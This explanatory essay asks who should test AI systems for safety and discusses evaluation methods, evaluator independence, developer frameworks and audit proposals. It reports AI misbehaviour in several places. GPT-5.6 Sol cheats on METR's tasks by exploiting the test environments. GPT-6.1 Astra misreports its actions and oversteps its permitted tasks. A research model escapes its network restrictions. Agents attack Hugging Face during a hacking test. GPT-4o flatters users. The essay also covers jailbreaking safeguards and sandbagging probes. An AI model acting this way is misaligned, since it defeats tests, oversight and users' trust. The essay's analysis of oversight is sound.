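# Who Should Test AI Systems for Safety: Developers, Independent Assessors, Governments or the Public

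## What a safety evaluation is and what makes it independent

A safety evaluation of an AI system is a structured test or review of what harm the system could do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these evaluations before they release a model, and the results help them decide whether to release it, to whom and with what protections. When they release a model, they report some of the results in a document called a system card. Outside organisations test some of the same models. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are only a few dozen of these organisations worldwide. Those that test a model before release mostly do so on terms the developer sets.

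Somebody has to choose the scope of every evaluation (the system version, risks, uses and parts of the company it covers) and its method (tasks, tools, effort, scoring, comparison group and pass mark). People who think AI systems need testing disagree about who should make these choices.

### What evaluators look for

Much of the work concerns dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or to break into a well-defended network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual methods. The cheapest is an automated set of questions. Another AI model often grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. In an agent evaluation, the model gets tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand, usually trying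 each scenario once. An uplift study compares people who have the AI's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closest to answering the question people care about, which is whether AI makes it easier to cause harm, but they are too slow to run for every risk.

A model's behaviour is separate from its capabilities, since a model may be able to deceive its users but never do it. For GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted flags for serious misaligned conduct, meaning conduct that departs from what the operators want. It reported roughly half as many flags as for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators test safeguards by attacking them, trying to talk a model out of its refusals or slip a harmful request past its filters. Reviews of company practice cover the people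 and systems around the model. In March 2026, for example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company.

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that results feed into release through a loop of testing, fixing and retesting. Many developers also have written policies that require stronger safeguards or a halt when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk, called a threshold. OpenAI treats a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra met this threshold, strengthened its protections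 against harmful cyber actions, and released the model. Meeting the threshold meant that safeguards were required, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were good enough.

The AI Security Institute considers the science of evaluation too new to certify a system as safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test setting. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

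### The choices behind a result

Before a safety evaluation can produce a result, someone must choose the model version, the risks covered, the effort put into eliciting capabilities, the tools, the scoring, the threshold, the time allowed and what to publish. In a developer-run evaluation, the company makes all these choices, runs the tests and reports the results itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, internal teams normally assess a model's capabilities and then the measures against misuse, and outsiders may confirm or supplement their work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, described developer testing more critically at a workshop: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024).

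The first step in an evaluation is choosing which version of the model to test. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, before release, and they can offer any of them for testing, with or without safety training and filters. A test with these safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, while a test with them off shows what someone who had defeated them could get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the biological content filter switched off.

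Evaluators also choose which risks to test for. The AI Security Institute gives priority to misuse in chemistry, biology and cyber attacks, to effects on society, to systems that act on their own, and to safeguards. Another evaluator would choose different risks. A risk that nobody tests for produces no result, which a hurried reader can mistake for a sign of safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that even outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people if policymakers design it badly.

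Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools or further training. An evaluator who makes little effort will underestimate the model's abilities. Evaluators keep practice tasks separate from test tasks because practising on the test tasks would lead them to overestimate those abilities. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it has a long way to go before it can claim to elicit the most that a motivated user could. Elicitation is hard to police because a company that wants a low score can try less hard without falsifying anything, and outsiders can't detect this from the score alone.

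An agent evaluation runs the model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use a computer, retry and keep notes. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another.

Scoring covers what counts as success, who judges it, and what the evaluator compares it with. For example, OpenAI found that Astra drew half as many flags as Sol, a model that METR had caught cheating in tests more often than any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. OpenAI's flags and METR's cheating rate are different measures, so METR's finding doesn't prove anything against Astra, but Astra's flag rate could still be high even at half of Sol's.

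The score is then judged against a threshold. The AI Security Institute wants evaluators to define in advance which results would cross it. Under company policies, the developer both writes the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it, and wording like "many hardened real-world critical systems" leaves much to judgement.

The time allowed limits everything above. The AI Security Institute estimates that a light automated check takes one to two weeks from start to report, a standard test with manual work takes one to two weeks of testing, and a deep assessment can take several weeks. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra and narrowed its work to fit, but got four, according to NPR. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit evaluator, said outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

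Last, someone decides what to publish. For a system card, that is the developer, even when the results come from outsiders. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded in late 2025 that OpenAI has the final say over which excerpts of an outside report go into the card. System cards also often leave out how a test worked. To address this, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that would show readers what a chemical or biological test measured, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the decision.

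### A worked example: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 isolates the effect of one choice, how to score the model's results. METR measured the model's time horizon, a metric introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model itself works.

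METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long most tasks take people by using the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a logistic curve relating the model's probability of success to human task length, and finds the length at which that probability is 50%. The version of the suite that METR used for Sol has 228 tasks (METR, 2026), but few are long enough to test a model this strong. METR treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

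Sol cheated a lot. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score such runs, and it calculated the time horizon under three rules.

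| How METR treated cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The estimates all come from the same model and the same runs. Marking a long task as failed pulls the crossing point towards shorter tasks, and marking it as solved pushes it beyond what the suite can measure. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that rule extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and higher for the newest models. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats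 so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out, Sol ranks roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 on the standard rule. The 270-hour estimate, by contrast, is nearly seven working weeks.

More than one of these rules has some merit. Cheating counts as failure if the evaluation is meant to measure what the model can do when it keeps to the task. But finding a hole in the test environment is also a skill, and someone worried about hacking might not want to score it as zero. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so those earlier choices affect how much this one matters.

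METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-run trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The judgement that mattered for the release therefore relied partly on the developer's own numbers. METR published all three estimates. If it had followed its standard method and published only the 11.3-hour estimate, it would not have broken any of its own rules, and the model would have looked unremarkable to readers.

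### The dimensions of independence

A third-party assessment is an evaluation or review by an organisation separate from the developer, with or without special access. Being separate does not make an organisation independent. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for reporting evaluations, has distinct entries for how the evaluator was selected, its conflicts of interest, its pay, its level of access, and the time and computing power it had. It helps to consider money, choice of evaluator, scope, access, staff and publication separately, because an evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another.

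METR has strong financial independence because it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. However, it accepts free model access and computing from the companies, and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and refuses any funding that depends on the results. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes subtler ties, such as reliance on repeat contracts from one developer, or staff who still hold shares in a former employer.

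METR takes no payment, but it can't choose its subjects freely, because the developer of a closed model decides who can test it before release. Of the 22 entries in METR's list of its evaluations and reviews from March 2023 to September 2026, 19 are partnerships with a developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern models that anyone can download, made by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen).

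Outside evaluators may also control how they test but not how their findings are rated and reported. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its outside evaluators choose their own methods. The company's internal experts then rated how severe the findings were and wrote the reports.

Evaluators can have several types of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs, as a customer does, though the filters may be removed. With access to internals, an evaluator can see or change the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) or gradients (how its output would shift if its parameters changed), or change its parameters through further training. Access to non-public documents includes training data, internal test results and incident reports, which an evaluator needs to judge the company as well as the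 model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives activations and gradients as examples of adequate access. Yet the highest level of technical access that OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported in late 2025 was black-box use of a model without its safety training, and Google DeepMind reported black-box use with filters off. For Sol, METR got a little more, including the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it answers) and some information about incidents inside OpenAI.

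Staff ties are harder to avoid. METR works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies, and it disclosed in one report that some of the people involved had close personal relationships with company staff. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that leading evaluators are so closely tied to the industry, through donors and staff who move between the two, that the word "independent" is misleading. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Both points can be true, and if they are, evaluators should at least disclose their ties.

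In the Sol test, METR was least independent in what it could publish. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR reported an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and said that it changed no conclusions. METR was unpaid and used its own tasks and scoring rule, but OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

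### AEF-1, a standard built on disclosure

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, groups its conditions into five categories: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, freedom over analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio's own version lets a developer ask for information to be removed before publication to protect confidential business information, but never to hide a poor result.

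Some of AEF-1's conditions are strict requirements. For example, the company under test must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Most of the others work as a list of things to disclose. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio had four for Astra and reported both figures. The shortfall did not invalidate the assessment, so readers have to decide how much to discount the result.

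Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, looks for gaps in the disclosure standard's questions. The checklist question on employment covers staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors while they evaluate, so it misses someone who left one of those companies last month or has an offer pending from one. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. His best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job and the checklist answer was still "No". He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR does seem to have told its readers about the talks, though AEF-1 didn't require it to. He also notes that an evaluator must disclose a competitor's stake in it, but that no clause expressly forbids a competitor from controlling it. These gaps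 look easy to close, but no checklist can remove an evaluator's dependence on the developer inviting it back.

### From the GPT-4 test to embedded assessors

Outside testing of this kind is only a few years old. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team had access to several early versions of the model but not the final one, which could take in more text at once and solved problems better. The team also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgement would need both the final model and the ability to fine-tune it. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the release. METR later called the work an informal pilot and asked people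 to stop saying that it had audited GPT-4.

Governments began building testing institutes in late 2023. Private evaluators also gained wider access over this period, and by 2026 METR was reviewing developers' written arguments about risk as well as testing their models. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced the field's first embedded assessors, from the consulting firm Accenture. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices and systems for a set period. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. Days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees and no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture appears to meet the access condition but not the commercial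 one. OpenAI followed with its own embedded assessors in November.

### Four positions

Four views compete over who should choose the scope and method of these tests.

- The developer should, on the first view, because its own teams already assess capabilities and safeguards and outsiders serve best by supplying what OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls "additional evidence" for its claims.
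- Private independent assessors should, according to the AI Evaluator Forum and its allies, because specialists who keep editorial control and have deep access can check claims that a company has an interest in making.
- Governments should, others hold, because a state body can use secret intelligence about threats and a legislature can compel access that a private evaluator has to negotiate for.
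- An open public should, in the view of many academic and civil-society researchers, because people with many kinds of expertise will look for harms that no appointed assessor thought of, provided the law protects them when they do.

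## The case for testing by the developer

A developer can test a model while it is still in training, months before anyone outside the company sees it, and can stop training if something looks wrong. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a flaw in the network set-up and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An outside evaluator brought in two weeks before release would have had a finished model to test and, at best, a written account of the incident.

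Developers can also see more of what a model does than outside evaluators can. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave outside evaluators models that answer harmful requests and, in several cases, access to the chain of thought. It doesn't mention access to a model's internal activity.

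A third argument is that developers are better equipped than most outsiders to elicit a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gives the example of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. It was concerned that someone could train a model further to help with a biological or cyber attack, so it trained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it and measured the result. It judged that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the computing power and expertise to repeat the experiment, so it asked outsiders to review its methods instead. They recommended changes over several weeks, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

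Testing by the developer also helps keep dangerous information secret. A realistic biological test contains information that could help an attacker, and every extra organisation that handles it could leak it. The developer also has to answer for the outcome. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, although that is a small sum for companies of this size.

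These are good reasons for developers to run tests, but weaker reasons for them to choose which risks count and what the pass mark is. A regulator could set the pass mark and leave the testing to the company, which would keep nearly all the advantages above. Anyone defending the developer's control over scope and method has to show that companies use that control well.

### From threshold to release at OpenAI

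OpenAI first decides which dangers to track. A capability qualifies if OpenAI can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm that would be immediate or impossible to undo, and that would not have been possible with the tools of 2021. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

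Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the areas it tracks in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. The company has since had to cover more areas to comply with Californian and European rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers "harmful manipulation" and counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe. However, OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before release.

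Next, OpenAI measures capabilities by running automated tests on every model the framework covers before deploying it. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolds available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to elicit them.

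The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper work, such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study. It weighs all the evidence, not only the scores, and can use this discretion to be cautious. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its own evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

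If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI writes a safeguards report that sets out the ways severe harm could occur, which safeguard addresses each one, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. To show that malicious users can't cause the harm, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses to help and resists attempts to trick it, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trusted people have access. The evidence can include red-teaming results and how quickly the company fixes known jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals). The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard the framework doesn't define numerically.

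The group's judgement also depends on what competitors do, because OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor.

Finally, the group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. The leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers.

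Under OpenAI's framework, outsiders take part only if the company invites them. OpenAI will work with third parties to test capabilities "if we deem" that a model warrants deeper testing and when this is "available and feasible". A similar condition applies to outside tests of safeguards, and the advisory group may seek independent expert opinions. The framework does not require outside tests, even for a Critical model. In practice, OpenAI has invited outsiders to test models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they tested autonomy, deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. The voluntary White House Accord, which OpenAI signed in September 2026, calls for an external auditor.

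### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy once worked much like OpenAI's, with capability thresholds that triggered specific safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies instead on two kinds of published document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for the company's safety work, and a risk report presents the company's arguments about how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic also now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

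OpenAI and Anthropic use test results differently. OpenAI may conclude from a result that a model has crossed a threshold, which triggers a requirement for safeguards. Anthropic mostly uses results as evidence in a written argument about risk. Outsiders can dispute a published argument more easily than a private committee decision, and METR and others have reviewed some of Anthropic's arguments. But an argument commits the company to less than a threshold does. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances, but Anthropic appoints the reviewers.

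### Why OpenAI thinks outside tests can mislead

In May 2026 OpenAI published a playbook for outside evaluators. Its main argument is that a score means little unless readers know what claim the test was meant to support and how the evaluator set it up. The playbook separates claims about the most a model can do, how well safeguards hold, and how models compare. A test set up for one kind of claim can give a wrong answer about another.

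An evaluator who wants to compare models should use the same scaffold (OpenAI calls it a harness), or the same few, for all of them. But a shared scaffold may lack a feature that one model needs for long tasks, and the results will then understate the most that model can do. On OpenAI's simulated computer networks, GPT-5.5 did better at hacking when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves the important information as a long task goes on. An evaluator whose scaffold lacked compaction would have reported less hacking ability than customers could get from the model.

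The token budget has a similar effect. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. OpenAI advises describing such a score as performance under that budget, never as the most the model can do.

Tests of safeguards can mislead in the same way. The Institute's red team got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI supplied. The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool that kept the successful attack going across turns. A team that only typed prompts by hand might have overestimated the safeguards.

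The playbook also lists ways a score can be wrong even when the test is set up well. One is cheating, which complicated METR's test of Sol. Discounting cheating by GPT-5.4 cut METR's estimate of that model's time horizon from about 13 hours to about six. A model can also refuse a task it could have done, or know the answer because the task appeared in its training data. Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing.

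A model might even underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI, tested GPT-5.5 for this by telling it, in effect, that a high score might lead the company to block its release. The model still answered correctly. However, in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. The good result is harder to trust if the model knew what the evaluators wanted to see.

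OpenAI is right about most of this, and its advice would improve many outside reports, but that is a weak argument for leaving tests to the developer. Outside evaluators produced several of the playbook's best examples, including the corrected time horizon and the attack on the safeguards. The faults the playbook describes can spoil an internal test just as easily, and a company has more reason than an outsider to accept a low capability score without question. Some of the remedies also depend on the developer, because evaluators need time, computing power, reasoning traces and advice on how to get the best from a model. An evaluator who gets four days can't follow much of the playbook. OpenAI says it now supplies some of what evaluators need.

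### Internal tests that stopped a release

The best evidence for the developers' case is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and put it into ChatGPT and Codex.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and Mint adds that it used external tools when that was unsafe. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,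 described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits.

No outsider forced OpenAI's decision, which left the company without a flagship product on the eve of its developer conference. A company in a hurry could have called the faults minor. OpenAI's response to these tests is hard to explain if internal tests are only for show.

Still, this is one case, and the circumstances were unusual. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for slower development. A release that looked reckless would have done OpenAI more damage than usual that month. Jain's public explanation gave no failure rate or pass mark. The UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released earlier in September, was more likely than older OpenAI models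 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. Without a published pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell why it released Astra and held back the other model.

After the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research.

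The September escape led to another halt, which lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. So the company can stop when it chooses to, and it has done so even though it lost time. But these episodes also count against the case for testing by developers, because the attack on Hugging Face arose from a developer's own testing.

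### Internal tests that gave way

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained in a post-mortem what had gone wrong. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, so they had no measurements to support their concern. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

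OpenAI had updated the Preparedness Framework ten days before that release, and sycophancy fell outside all three of its tracked areas. The company could therefore follow its written process fully and still release the update. OpenAI responded by promising to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise. By then OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that worried it, which probably made the warning harder to overrule.

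The Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. Staff and outside groups told the newspaper that they now had days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The 2025 framework contains the same reasoning, that OpenAI was releasing models more often and so needed tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper checks.

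Automation may well let a company test faster without losing much, but it works best for dangers that someone has already written a test for. No one had written a test for the flaw in GPT-4o, and people noticed it by talking to the model.

Accounts also conflict over who does the testing at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. Outsiders have little evidence beyond these two accounts.

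### What became of the promises to pause

A promise to stop is the strongest commitment a developer can attach to its own tests, and Anthropic weakened its promise in 2026. Its earlier policy required it to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards the company had ready. Semafor reported that February, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under version 3.0 of the policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

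Anthropic replies that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. That is a reasonable argument, and if a company believes it, saying so is more honest than leaving a promise in place that it expects to break. But the new condition for pausing depends on how competitors are doing as well as on how dangerous the model is, so no test result, however bad, can trigger a pause by itself.

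In its 2025 framework, OpenAI still promises to halt further development if a model is Critical, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This promise is hard to apply because the framework describes safeguards for High models only. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But eleven days after saying that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

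By then OpenAI had paused a significant share of its work on Astra but allowed some training and evaluation to continue under tighter controls. Read strictly, the promise required all development to stop until the new standard existed, but the tighter controls could also be read as the new standard. OpenAI decided which reading applied, as with the threshold.

OpenAI has also started using safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. In September 2026 it called them an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

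### How SaferAI grades the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, has graded what these policies commit companies to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion its framework ignores and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores.

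| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

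The standard is deliberately high, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young field will fall short of it. Companies will find it harder to dismiss the last row of the table, which shows that a company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had already made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

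Almost none of the 12 frameworks has a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, which is a serious gap if the developer alone chooses what to test. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept, which makes it hard for outsiders to say that a company has exceeded its limit.

The grades have limits. Anthropic's is for a policy it has since replaced. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers also graded only what the frameworks promise, so a company could earn marks for a threshold that is far too lenient, while one that tests carefully but writes little down would do badly. Companies don't always keep their promises, either. xAI undertook to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Stelling and colleagues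 conclude that, without independent auditing, outsiders can't tell a careful company with a thin policy from a careless one with a good policy.

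## The case for private independent assessors

Developers could answer some criticism of their testing by publishing more about it, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this would not be enough. Companies have good reason to keep much of the important information confidential. A full account of a model's safeguards, for example, could help someone break them. Much of the detail also needs an expert to interpret it. Brundage and colleagues want AI to have an equivalent of financial auditing, in which qualified outsiders inspect confidential records and publish a conclusion that investors can rely on.

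Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). He and his co-authors expect confidential information to become more important. Companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where no customer can test them. Systems will also be harder to judge from their outputs if they consist of many interacting models or underperform on purpose.

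Supporters of independent assessment argue that a company's staff can miss risks that people with other expertise would notice. A safety team under pressure to meet a launch date may also narrow its tests or approve a model too early. Outside assessors don't share that deadline, and those with access to several companies can compare them. Customers and insurers could rely on one shared audit of a model instead of each investigating it themselves.

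Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists to do this work or keep up with the technology. They also don't want a single institution to control all oversight of AI. They propose that private organisations carry out audits while governments set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI or hope to, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain if governments adopt the plan, much as developers gain from testing themselves.

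### What an audit would cover

The plan rests on eight principles:

- Audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a system, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms that grow out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.
- Auditors judge the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions.
- Each audit states how much confidence readers can place in it, on a scale of four levels.
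- Auditors get access that is deep enough to convince a sceptic, under security that protects the company's secrets.
- Monitoring continues after the report, and a conclusion lapses when the system changes in a way that matters.
- Auditors have the right expertise and are free of commercial and political influence.
- Auditors choose their own measures and criteria within a standard process that another auditor could repeat.
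- Reports set out the scope, the exclusions, the level of confidence and the reasoning. The company's board gets the full version and the public gets at least a summary.

The second principle would change current practice most, because outside assessors mostly test models. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a company controls its main product well, while an internal model with wider permissions is much riskier. Or the company might loosen a filter a week after the test. The OpenAI model that got past its network restrictions in September 2026 was still in training, so an audit of released products would have missed it.

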